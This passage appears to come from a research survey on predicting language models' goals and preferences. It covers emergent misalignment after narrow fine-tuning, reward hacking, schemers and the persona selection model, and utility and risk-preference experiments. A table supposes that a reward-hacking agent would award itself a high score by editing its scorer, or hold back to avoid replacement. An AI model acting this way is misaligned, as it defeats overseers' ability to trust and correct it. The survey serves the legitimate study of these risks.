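The effect also occurs in models other than GPT-4o and with training data other than code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. But the effect depends heavily on the context of the training examples. It does not appear when the users in those examples ask for insecure code, as a referee notes in the *Peer Review File* for the *Nature* article.

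*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* describes a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict this result. Its explanation resembles the one for CoinRun. A model can learn to do harm only on the narrow task, but the general solution is more stable and more efficient, so training tends to find it. Simplicity favoured a narrower goal than intended in CoinRun and a broader change than intended here, so it is hard to use for forecasting without already knowing which solutions are simple for the network.

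Early evidence suggests that measurements taken before training may help predict how a model will behave afterwards. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow fine-tuning affected how aligned a model's answers were much more on some questions than on others. They recorded the model's internal activity as it read each question before fine-tuning, and used these recordings to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

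### Models that contradict themselves

A model with a misaligned answer rate of 20% might have a stable disposition on each question, giving a hostile answer to the same fifth of them every time. The same rate could also come from a model that has no such disposition and gives a hostile answer to any question one time in five.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, tested for this. They wrote 175 short questions, chosen so that neither ambiguity nor indifference would easily excuse contradictory answers. One of them is whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They put each question to each model 20 times, and a separate language model sorted the answers into groups that no single sincere speaker could hold together. If a fraction $p_k$ of the answers falls into group $k$, the spread is

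$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

and $e^H$ is the effective number of positions. With all 20 answers in one group, it is 1. With 19 answers in one group and a single dissenter, it is 1.22, and with an even split between two groups it is 2.

Sixteen standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic held about 1.06 positions per question on average. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the insecure code data held about 2.4, a spread of 0.89. When Graham and colleagues asked it to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities in 20 attempts, while the original GPT-4.1 took the same position every time. Another model, fine-tuned on data that matched Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him, often answered as Hitler when asked "Who are you?" and was equally likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?"

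Some of this inconsistency may come from a general loss of ability. The insecure code model lost 16 percentage points on a test of school mathematics, and a model fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking lost 20. But most of the other fine-tuned models lost no ability and still gave contradictory answers more often than the standard models. Mixing ordinary data into the training set restored consistency in two models fine-tuned on politically slanted economics answers, though Graham and colleagues ran few such trials. They also note that the questions they count as clear-cut tend to be ones that developers train standard models to answer firmly, so the comparison may favor those models. The test covers only repeated answers to the same question, so a model can pass it and still be inconsistent in other ways.

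Despite the contradictions, training on insecure code did make hostile answers more common on unrelated subjects, and anyone who deploys such a model should expect hostile answers. But the contradictions make those answers weaker evidence of a malicious goal. If a model had such a goal, we could represent it with a utility function that favours harm and calculate what the model would do with access to a bank account. When one answer expresses a desire for power and the next a desire for a better world, the evidence only lets us predict how often each kind of answer will appear.

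Asking several questions in the same conversation would show whether hostile answers cluster, which asking each question in a fresh conversation can't. Suppose the model in effect takes on a character at the start of each conversation, and the character is hostile 20% of the time. Two questions in the same conversation would then both get hostile answers about 20% of the time. If each answer were an independent draw, both would be hostile only 4% of the time. A long task might go wrong from beginning to end in one run out of five in the first case, and in scattered places in nearly every run in the second.

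### Selection by reward and selection of a character

Two recent accounts try to predict what a system will pursue after training. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model in December 2025. It treats each possible motivation as a candidate, and asks which candidates would lead to actions in training that cause the training process to keep them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, sorts the successful candidates into three families:

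- Fitness-seekers want reward, or something close to it, such as being selected for deployment.
- Schemers want something else in the long run, such as power, and seek selection as a means to it.
- Kludges are bundles of narrower motives that happen to earn reward in training, such as writing in the answers to tests and flattering users.

The best candidates in each family behave alike in training, so reward alone can't determine which one training produces. Redwood Research suggests that fitness-seekers and schemers have the advantage of a single goal that applies everywhere. But schemers have to reason from their distant goal to the need to be selected, and training might remove that extra step because the step never changes what they do.

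Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, because it has to predict text written by and about people. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. Marks and colleagues predict that each training example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt.

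In its strictest form, this is Bayesian updating. Suppose the model starts by assigning 99% probability to a decent programmer and 1% to a malicious one. The decent programmer leaves an unrequested security hole in 1% of answers, and the malicious one in 50%. One insecure example multiplies the odds of malice by 50, raising the probability of malice to about 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both programmers would have supplied it, and the probability would have stayed at 1%. This matches the exception in the *Nature* experiments. Developers already apply the idea in inoculation prompting, where they rewrite training prompts so that an undesirable answer counts as following instructions.

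Real fine-tuning does not follow this calculation exactly. A model that was 96% malicious would give hostile answers to more than a fifth of the questions, and someone playing Hitler would not tell the user that he was Hitler. Marks and colleagues consider the strict form somewhat too strong, and they attribute other odd contradictions to a model trying and failing to portray a character. That may be correct, but an account that can explain both good and bad portrayals rules out less behaviour.

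Suppose a coding agent learned during reinforcement learning to pass faulty tests by writing the expected answers into its code. The explanations below all fit what it did in training, but they predict different behavior when a user asks it for advice on a private matter that nobody will score, and when it finds that it can edit the program that scores its work.

| Explanation | Private advice, no score | Access to the scoring program |
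|---|---|---|
| It wants reward | Probably answers as if someone were scoring it | Gives itself a high score |
| It wants long-term power | Answers helpfully while that keeps it in use | Leaves the program alone if tampering could get it replaced |
| It has a bundle of narrow motives | Answers as it learned to answer such questions | Probably does nothing new |
| It portrays a dishonest character | Sometimes gives harmful or deceitful advice | May cheat here too, as such a person might |

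The top three rows come from the behavioural selection model and the last from the persona account. The fine-tuning results support the last row, at least for advice. The model that Graham and colleagues fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking sometimes wrote that it aimed to dominate people, which had nothing to do with its training tasks. But it learned by imitating finished examples, and it was among the models that lost ability and contradicted themselves the most. An agent that discovered reward hacking itself during long reinforcement learning might turn out differently.

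Inoculation prompting makes sense for this agent under both accounts, but for different reasons. In the persona account, if the training prompts allow passing the tests by any means, a character who does so is merely obedient. In the behavioural selection model, an agent that simply follows instructions would otherwise have lost reward by solving the problems honestly. With the new prompts it gets as much reward as the cheats, so training does not select against it. The persona account therefore supports a firmer forecast that the agent will behave well elsewhere, while the behavioural selection model implies only that an obedient agent could survive alongside the reward-seekers and schemers.

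The accounts are compatible, and a forecaster could use both. Redwood Research says that which of the equally successful motivations emerges depends on "implicit priors", meaning whatever makes training more likely to produce one than another. The persona account is a proposal about those priors. Krakovna and Kramar needed to assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits, but under this account it is more likely to produce goals that a character in the training text might have.

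It is uncertain how long that will hold. Goal-directed behaviour does not have to come from a persona, since networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning alone, without human text to supply a character. Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning would give models more opportunity to develop goals that do not come from a persona. However, developers greatly increased such training during 2025, and Marks and colleagues had not noticed their account's predictions getting worse.

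Some evidence suggests that a model's preferences also affect text it writes outside the Assistant's role. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message, instead of replying to it, when the user was about to flip a coin to decide whether to assign a harmless probability problem or a plan to poison a city's water. The model wrote that the coin had come up for the harmless task 88% of the time and for the poisoning 1% of the time. The version from before assistant training typically gave the two sides about equal chances. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found an internal signal that tracked which tasks two open models preferred as the Assistant. Strengthening this signal also changed the models' choices when they played other characters, and made an evil character more evil. The models seem to use partly the same mechanism to form preferences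 as different characters, with the character determining what they prefer.

Neither account covers everything that could change a system's goals after training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says the model leaves out the effect of an AI system's own reflection, which might matter most. It also predicts that motivations will shift during deployment as systems gain memory and communicate with each other. If that happens, a forecast based on training would need updating while the system is in use.

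## Whether language models have consistent preferences

If training doesn't settle what a language model will pursue, a forecaster can give the trained model choices and check whether they are consistent. Graham and colleagues found that standard models usually take the same position when asked the same question 20 times. But to fit a utility function, a model's choices between different pairs of options must also agree with each other, and they should remain consistent when an experimenter reorders the options or slightly improves one of them.

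### The forced-choice method

Most of the evidence comes from forced choices, in which the model has to pick one of two options. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, developed the version that later researchers have copied and criticised. It has five steps:

1. The researchers write a list of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues used 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property".
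2. They show the model two outcomes, A and B, ask which state of the world it would prefer, and tell it to answer with one letter.
3. They repeat the question in both orders and count how often the model picks each outcome.
4. They fit a utility to every outcome, so that larger differences in utility go with more lopsided counts.
5. They use these utilities to predict the model's choices between pairs that they left out of the fitting.

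Suppose a model picks a parrot over a kayak 9 times out of 10 when the parrot is option A, and 5 times out of 10 when it is option B. The researchers average the two rates and record that the model picks the parrot 70% of the time. A model that always answered "A" would score 50%, the same as an indifferent model. Averaging over both orders keeps a habit of answering "A" from looking like a preference for the parrot, but it also hides how strong the habit is.

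To fit the utilities, Mazeika and colleagues use a random utility model in which the noise follows a normal distribution. The probability that the model picks $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is an outcome's average utility, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its noise, and $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability. If both variances are 0.5, the parrot's 70% implies that its utility is about 0.52 higher than the kayak's. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, an algorithm selects the pairs that are likely to be most informative.

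The last step is an easy form of held-out prediction, because it asks the same question about new pairs of the same outcomes. Knowing that the parrot has a utility of 1.3 doesn't help us estimate the utility of an outcome that wasn't on the list.

### Coherence in more capable models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models and compared the results with each model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They drew three outcomes at a time and checked whether the model's preferences were circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that chose at random would be circular one time in four, because the three choices can come out in eight ways and two of those are circular. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices also predicted its other choices more accurately in more capable models.

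The researchers then tested lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by probability. This was also true when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the weighted average of the utilities of individual Democratic candidates winning. This is better evidence of expected utility maximisation than a lack of cycles in the model's preferences, because a system could rank every outcome consistently and still value lotteries in some other way.

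The evidence on completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues treat the more decisive choices of larger models as a sign of completeness. But a model that has to answer "A" or "B" cannot show that it lacks a preference. To find one of Thornley's preferential gaps, researchers would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the model's choices change.

### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely alarming numbers in *Utility Engineering* are its exchange rates between human lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

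$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

where $N$ is a number of lives, $a$ is how strongly utility responds to that number, and $b$ is a level for the country. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan, and it put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

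A rate of ten to one sounds like a strong preference, but this formula can also produce it from a weak one. If $a$ is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is $e^{(b_1 - b_2)/a}$. It can be high because the countries' levels are far apart, or because $a$ is small and the model hardly responds to the number of lives. Here are two invented models, with noise variances that add up to 1:

| | Responds strongly to numbers | Responds weakly to numbers |
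|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 0.1 |
| Difference between the countries' levels | 2.3 | 0.23 |
| Exchange rate | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Picks one Japanese life over one American life | 99% of the time | 59% of the time |
| Picks 200 lives over 100 in the same country | 76% of the time | 53% of the time |

The model on the right has only a slight preference for Japanese lives. Its exchange rate is high mainly because it barely distinguishes 200 lives from 100. The curve fits both models perfectly, so we can't tell from a good fit which kind GPT-4o is. We would need to see $a$ alongside the exchange rate.

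The model's answer may also depend on its beliefs, because the question describes the outcomes as "observations about the state of the world" and is about the state they imply. A model might take lives saved in Pakistan as a sign that hospitals there are improving, and choose that outcome for that reason, without valuing Pakistanis more than Americans.

Mazeika and colleagues treat the fitted rates as the model's implicit values, though they acknowledge that the same model may deny any such preference if asked outright. But the rates and the denial are both stated preferences, so we can't infer from either what a system built on GPT-4o would do if it allocated medicine. A consistent lean towards some countries is a good reason to test such a system before anyone uses it, though it doesn't justify expecting the system to sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person.

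### Making one option better

If a model prefers A to B and we improve A, it should still prefer A to B. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models do this. They took outcomes from the list that Mazeika and colleagues had used and asked Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 to turn each one into a "ladder" of seven versions, from least to most desirable, with the original as the fourth. They told Opus to change only one feature, such as the quality of a generator. After human checks and an audit by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 100 ladders remained.

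Each model compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 statements from outside the ladder, seeing each pair 10 times in each order. For one ladder and one statement, this gives seven win rates, one per step. The sequence passes if the rates never fall from one step to the next, as in 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%. If the fifth rate were 48%, the sequence would fail, because the model would pick the fifth step less often than the fourth even though the fifth is better. Strict monotonicity is the share of these sequences that pass.

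| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning before answering made all three sizes of GPT-5.4 more consistent, but it made GLM-4.5 less consistent. Larger models were not always more consistent. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full-sized GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 with only 8 billion parameters scored 60.0%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training a small model on a larger one's outputs might make the small model more consistent, although they did not test this.

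The models could identify the better versions. When GPT-5.4 reasoned about two versions from the same ladder side by side, it picked the better one 99.4% of the time. It made mistakes when it compared each version with something else.

Still, a pass rate of 58.6% is less chaotic than it sounds, because a sequence can fall at any of six steps and one fall is enough to fail. If falls occurred independently, this pass rate would mean that the win rate fell at about one step in twelve. A fall can also be as small as from 100% to 95%. Ajayi and colleagues therefore also tested how well the step number and the comparison statement predicted held-out choices. Given one trial in which the model picked the ladder's outcome and one in which it didn't, the prediction gave the first a higher probability about 92% of the time, compared with 66% when they shuffled the step numbers. A forecaster can thus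 predict that a much better generator will win more often, but not that every small improvement will help.

Strict monotonicity can also overstate consistency. A model that always picked the generator, whatever its quality, would pass because its win rate would never fall. Opus 4.6 has the highest score in the table, but its win rates hardly rose from one end of the ladders to the other. With reasoning, only 58.0% of its sequences had a statistically reliable upward trend, the lowest figure for any model. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised strict monotonicity but reduced the share of sequences with a reliable trend. Some of the gain may therefore come from firmer answers, which keep win rates at 0% or 100%, rather than from a better ability to distinguish quality.

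A flat sequence isn't necessarily a defect, though. If the choice is between one generator and a cure for a disease, the model should choose the cure however good the generator is. A model with a preferential gap could also keep choosing at the same rate after one option improves slightly, as the charity's system might when it compares a clinic with a library.

Ajayi and colleagues found that scores differed greatly by topic. Without reasoning, the average model scored 68% on life and species but only 38% on personal freedom. They suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text about topics such as freedom and religion. That is plausible, but they had only four ladders on life and species, three on personal freedom and one on religion. A few badly written ladders could account for much of the difference.

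### Choosing a task and then doing it

Choosing between descriptions of parrots and generators has no consequences for the model, but in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models from 10 companies start on the tasks they chose. In one experiment, the models chose between a short version of a job and one with twice as many items. Some jobs were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. In the second, the models picked one of two questions to answer, mostly from Quora. In the third, they chose between realistic work tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that covers 44 occupations. Wang and colleagues cut off the GDPval answers after 300 tokens, but the models didn't know this when they chose.

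These choices are revealed preferences because they determine what the model does next, although nobody knows whether sorting 160 words is a burden to a model. The models chose the short version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative and needed the same amount of text. They preferred explaining a concept to making an ethical judgement or recommending a product, and they avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The gap between a model's most and least preferred kinds of question was typically large enough for it to choose the preferred kind 97% of the time.

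These preferences may be mislabeled. The models ranked real-estate tasks low, but they may have been avoiding something else those tasks had in common, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If the models disliked long spreadsheets, for example, we would mispredict what they would do with a real-estate task that had none.

More capable models had fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycle rate on the Quora questions. However, many models favoured an option because of its position. Llama 3.3 70B had the most extreme bias, with odds of 257 to 1 that it would choose the first of two equally attractive GDPval tasks. Sonnet 4.5 had a strong bias towards the second task. Models that reasoned before choosing had smaller biases on average.

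A position bias can create cycles by itself. Suppose an experimenter asks about each pair of tasks once, with the two tasks in random order, and the model always picks the first. Its choices are then random, and about a quarter of all sets of three tasks will be circular. When Wang and colleagues excluded the models with strong position biases, the correlation on Quora weakened to −0.60. On GDPval it was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from no trend among the 13 remaining models.

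Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all the models, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That makes sense if the worry is exploitation, since a broker could choose the order of his offers, but less sense for prediction. A forecaster who knows that a model favours the first option can predict its choices better by adding one number to her utility model. A model whose ranking of the tasks was itself circular would be much harder to predict.

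### Why the results can both be right

Wang and colleagues found that consistency rises with capability, while Ajayi and colleagues found no steady rise with size. Wang and colleagues compared tasks from different categories, which often differed greatly in how much a model favoured them, whereas Ajayi and colleagues deliberately compared versions that were close together. Both findings could be correct, because a model may rank options consistently when its preferences between them are strong but inconsistently when they are slight.

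Suppose the wording of a comparison can shift a model's judgement by up to 0.1 in either direction. The model's choices among three tasks with utilities of 1, 2 and 3 will then never form a cycle. But if seven generators have utilities 0.05 apart, one of them may well win less often against a similar option than a generator with slightly lower utility does. This also explains how the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested could have so few cycles, since three outcomes drawn at random from 500 will seldom be nearly equal in utility.

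The measures differ too. A model that picks a worse generator 95% of the time and a better one only 90% of the time fails the monotonicity test, but its preferences don't form a cycle because it still prefers both generators to the alternative. Wang and colleagues also included a wider range of models, from a small 2024 model to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whereas the claim about size in *Incoherent Values?* relies mostly on three versions of GPT-5.4. Greater capability could reduce gross inconsistencies across that wider range but make little difference among recent models.

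### Six tests with investments

An option such as a parrot or a generator can differ from the alternatives in many ways. Buchanan and Foster avoided this problem by describing each investment with two numbers, its expected return and its standard deviation, which measures risk. The logit formula fits any model's single-token choices exactly, so the fit doesn't show that the scores behave like utilities. They used six tests to check whether the scores of their twelve models did.

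| Test | What a consistent model does | Result for the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Puts all its probability on the permitted letters | 76% to 100% |
| Reflexivity | Gives two identical investments the same probability | Score below 0.1 for nine models, at best 0.84 |
| Monotonicity | Favours an investment with a higher return and less risk | Always |
| Transitivity | Avoids cycles | 86% to 100% of the time |
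| Continuity | Passes through indifference as one investment gradually improves | Always |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the odds between two investments the same when a worse third one appears | Scores from 0.12 to 0.92 |

A score of 1 is perfect in the tests of reflexivity and independence. An independence score of 0.12 for one comparison means that adding the useless third investment changed the odds between the other two about fifteenfold. The completeness test checks only whether the model gives a permitted answer, so it can't detect preferential gaps either.

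The failures of reflexivity don't matter by themselves, because the two investments are identical. But the same position bias affects other close decisions. Buchanan and Foster showed seven open models each pair of investments in both orders and counted how often the model chose by position alone. Models never did this in 1,260 comparisons where one investment was plainly better, but they did it in 14% of comparisons that traded a higher return for more risk, and in 42% of those where the two investments had equal fitted utilities.

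### Measuring and changing a risk attitude

To measure the models' attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster fitted the utility function

$$V = \mu - \beta(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and a higher $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. Every model had a positive $\beta$, from about 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose the safe investment has a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the risky one has 10% and 30%. GPT-4o, with a $\beta$ of 0.007, values them at about 4.1 and 3.0 and leans towards the safe one. GPT-4o Mini, with a $\beta$ of 0.004, values them at 4.5 and 6.0 and leans towards the risky one. A customer who switched to the cheaper model could end up with a riskier portfolio without having asked for one.

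For some models, the measured attitude to risk depended on the layout of the question. Buchanan and Foster presented the same investments in three layouts. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, had a $\beta$ between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had a $\beta$ of 0.0091 in the original wording, 0.0058 in a reworded version and 0.0002 in a compact list, where it was almost risk-neutral. Its scores responded only weakly to the investments, which makes the ratio $\beta$ hard to estimate. Even so, using the original figure to predict its choices from the list would have badly overestimated its caution.

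Buchanan and Foster asked four small open models to explain their reasoning before choosing, but this did not solve the problem. The position bias became much stronger in three models and changed direction in the fourth, and the fitted risk attitudes rose in some cases and fell in others. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found smaller biases in models that reason. The difference may be that developers had trained those models to reason at length, while the small ones were only prompted to explain themselves.

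A developer can also train a model to have a chosen risk attitude. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned the small Llama model so that the difference between its scores for two investments matched the difference in $V$ for a target $\beta$. On new pairs of investments, the model trained with a target of 0.0045 had a fitted $\beta$ of 0.00456, and the one trained with a target of 0.0001 had a fitted $\beta$ of 0.000087. These errors are too large to be explained by the reported standard errors, but they would rarely change which investment the model chooses. Each training run took less than three hours.

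Teaching a model the right utilities did not automatically make it consistent. When the training concentrated on matching the utility function, the independence score fell from 0.92 to 0.59 for the more cautious model and to 0.36 for the nearly neutral one. Buchanan and Foster had to add training against specific inconsistencies, such as sensitivity to the order of the options and to a useless third option, which raised the scores to 0.80 and 0.95. We can predict how these models will choose between new investments in the same format, but we can't tell from this experiment whether they would be equally cautious with a company's computer security.

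### Human biases and imitation

People are often averse to risk as well, which raises the question of whether language models have the same biases as people. In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory to describe how people choose under risk. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, and give too much weight to small probabilities.

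Risk aversion alone is not evidence for prospect theory, because an agent that maximises expected utility as Bernoulli proposed is also averse to risk. An experimenter can tell the two theories apart by describing the same final amounts once as gains and once as losses. An expected utility maximiser whose utility depends only on the final amounts will make the same choice both times. Buchanan and Foster's prompts never change the reference point in this way, so their results can't show whether models weigh losses more heavily than gains.

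The lottery results from Mazeika and colleagues bear on how models weigh probabilities. If a model gave too much weight to small chances, its utility for a lottery would differ from the probability-weighted average utility of the prizes. These differences were smaller in more capable models, which therefore behaved less like people as prospect theory describes them. In choices over time, however, larger models behaved more like people. The researchers asked GPT-4o to choose between $1,000 now and another amount up to five years later. An exponential discounter reduces a reward's value by the same percentage for each month of delay, but GPT-4o reduced it by a smaller percentage as the delay grew. This pattern, called hyperbolic discounting, is common in people, and it fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The comparison leaves out models whose answers were too inconsistent to produce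 a discount curve.

Human text is an obvious source for such patterns, because it contains a great deal of cautious financial advice and many examples of people wanting their money now. Ajayi and colleagues tested a version of GLM-4.5 that had received no assistant training. On 99% of the ladders, knowing how its choices depended on the ladder step helped to predict held-out choices. But only 10.1% of its sequences passed the strict test, compared with 79.5% for the assistant version without reasoning. Pretraining may thus teach a model roughly which outcomes people consider better, and later training may make its choices more orderly. This evidence is weak because Ajayi and colleagues read this version's probabilities directly instead of asking it to answer.

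Wang and colleagues argue that some of the models' preferences are hard to explain by what developers reward. Companies want models that will do tedious work, yet the more capable models in the study avoided it more. The models could have picked up this aversion by imitating people, who complain about boring jobs far more often than they ask for them. The researchers did not test models without assistant training, so they could not tell whether the aversion came from pretraining.

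An attitude that a model learned by imitation can still be a preference, in the sense of a stable disposition to choose. Knowing where the attitude came from helps a forecaster judge what could change it. If a model avoids tedious work because its Assistant character resembles people who avoid it, the model might stop doing so when a company gives it the character of a clerk who enjoys filing. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* found that preferences can depend on the character, so the company would have to measure the clerk's preferences separately.

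## Whether a language model's beliefs predict its decisions

To predict whether a model will decide to test a patient for a disease, a forecaster needs to know both the model's preferences and the probability it assigns to the disease. To predict whether it will choose a parrot or a kayak, she needs to know only its preferences.

### Measuring the belief and the decision separately

Suppose a model assigns a patient a probability $p$ of having kidney disease and decides not to test for it. By the threshold rule, the model must weight a missed case less than $(1-p)/p$ times as heavily as a false alarm. That limit is 9 if $p$ is 10% and 1.5 if $p$ is 40%. The same decision is therefore consistent with a model that weights missed cases much more heavily than false alarms and with one that weights the two almost equally.

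Experimenters ask a language model for the probability in one conversation and the decision in another. Yamin and colleagues do this because asking people for a belief can change what they do next. Economists often pay people for accurate reports, which works if people want money. Nobody knows how to offer a language model a credible reward of this kind, so its stated probability could have no connection to its decisions, and researchers have to test whether it does.

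### One number for each case

Smolin and Wilder do not treat any single answer as the model's belief. They suppose that the model has a hidden degree of belief $z$, between 0 and 1, about each case, and infer it from many answers about that case. For each yes-or-no question $j$, the probability $P_j$ that the model answers yes depends on $z$ as follows:

$$\ln\frac{P_j}{1-P_j} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

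Both sides use the logarithm of the odds, so this is a form of the logit model. $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are the same for every case. Together they set the threshold, the belief at which the language model answers yes half the time, and $\beta_j$ sets how sharply its answers change around that point. Suppose the threshold is one third. If $\beta_j$ is 2, the language model tests a patient 64% of the time when its belief is 40%, and 20% of the time when its belief is 20%. If $\beta_j$ is 10, those rates become 95% and 0.1%.

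Smolin and Wilder assume that answers to questions asking for a probability scatter around $z$. This gives the hidden number a scale, so a $z$ of 0.3 means that the model would report 30% on average. They also assume that once we know $z$, knowing one answer doesn't help predict the others.

$z$ counts as a belief only because of these restrictions. If the formulas could take any shape, the digits of $z$ could record the model's answers, with 0.1011 standing for yes, no, yes, yes. One number would then fit any behaviour, much as the twitching robot's utility function did. Under the restricted formula, a model that usually tests patients at 20% and usually refuses to test those at 60% counts as a failure.

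Smolin and Wilder also tried more flexible versions, one with two hidden numbers per case and one with bends in the line relating belief to choice. Neither predicted noticeably better.

### Sixteen questions about one patient

The study tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three subjects. The kidney disease cases were patients from a US national health survey. In the cases from Werewolf, a party game in which some players are secretly werewolves, a model read the transcript available to one innocent player and decided whether to vote out another. In the social science cases, it read the versions of an experiment shown to two groups of participants and decided which one researchers should test again.

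Each case came with 16 questions. Three asked how likely something was, once as a number, once as a choice of ranges and once on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One simply asked for a decision. The other twelve asked for a decision given a probability threshold, a pair of costs or a bet, with four versions of each.

One patient is a 70-year-old man who does not smoke and reports no high blood pressure, diabetes or heart disease. Suppose a model believes he has a 25% chance of kidney disease. The table shows what the model should do in two versions of each framing.

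| Framing | Version with a one-third threshold | Version with a 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Screen if the probability is at least the threshold | 25% is below 33.3%, so do not screen | 25% is above 20%, so screen |
| A miss costs 2 or 4 times as much as a false alarm | Screening costs 0.75 and not screening 0.50, so do not screen | Screening costs 0.75 and not screening 1.00, so screen |
| A bet gains 2 or 4 points if he is ill and loses 1 if not | The bet is worth −0.25, so decline | The bet is worth +0.25, so accept |

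If the model declined to screen him in the first version but accepted the matching bet, no single belief could explain both answers unless the answers were noisy or the model also had some attitude to betting itself.

### How well one belief predicts the answers

Smolin and Wilder first fit the formulas on one set of cases. For each new case, they inferred $z$ from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the rest. They predicted all 13 decisions from the three probability reports, and the reports from the decisions.

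One measure of success was concordance, which is how often the predictions correctly ordered two cases in which a model gave different answers. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. Highly capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95. The predictions also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in these models' answers ($R^2$). Less capable models were much harder to predict.

A harder test used instructions of a kind that the fitting had left out. For this, Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate formulas with a single one:

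$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta\left(\ln\frac{z}{1-z} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the threshold that the instruction implies, such as one third for a bet that pays 2 to 1. A forecaster can calculate $t$ for a bet even if she has only seen the model respond to thresholds and costs. For the most capable models, predictions for an unseen framing, an unseen subject or both had an $R^2$ of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, with concordance close to 1.

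The forecaster may not need all 16 questions. For the best models, a single stated probability gave more than 90% of the predictive success that the other 15 answers gave together. The strongest model also switched decisions close to the threshold its instructions implied. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent medical decision. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be risk aversion.

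A model's belief about a case also depends partly on the reasoning it produces before stating that belief. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Predictions were also generally better when the probability and the decision followed the same reasoning. A forecaster who asks a model for its belief in one conversation is therefore partly measuring a different belief from the one that will guide its decision in another.

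### Estimating what a mistake costs

Most of those decisions came with a stated threshold, pair of costs or bet. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead tried to find out which costs a model uses when nobody gives it any. They tested four models on four medical tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants.

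The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. Deferring has the same penalty whether or not the patient is ill. If that penalty is 0.3, and the penalties are 1 for a false positive and 2 for a false negative, a model minimizes its expected penalty by ruling out the condition when the probability of illness is below 15%, diagnosing it above 70% and deferring in between. Yamin and colleagues took each language model's stated probability as its belief and used the logit model to find the penalties that made that language model's decisions most likely.

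They call these costs revealed preferences, but no patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the costs are closer to stated preferences. They also asked each model what costs it would use. The table shows how often a model's decisions were the lowest-cost ones under each set.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, when the prompt included the model's own stated probability |
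|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
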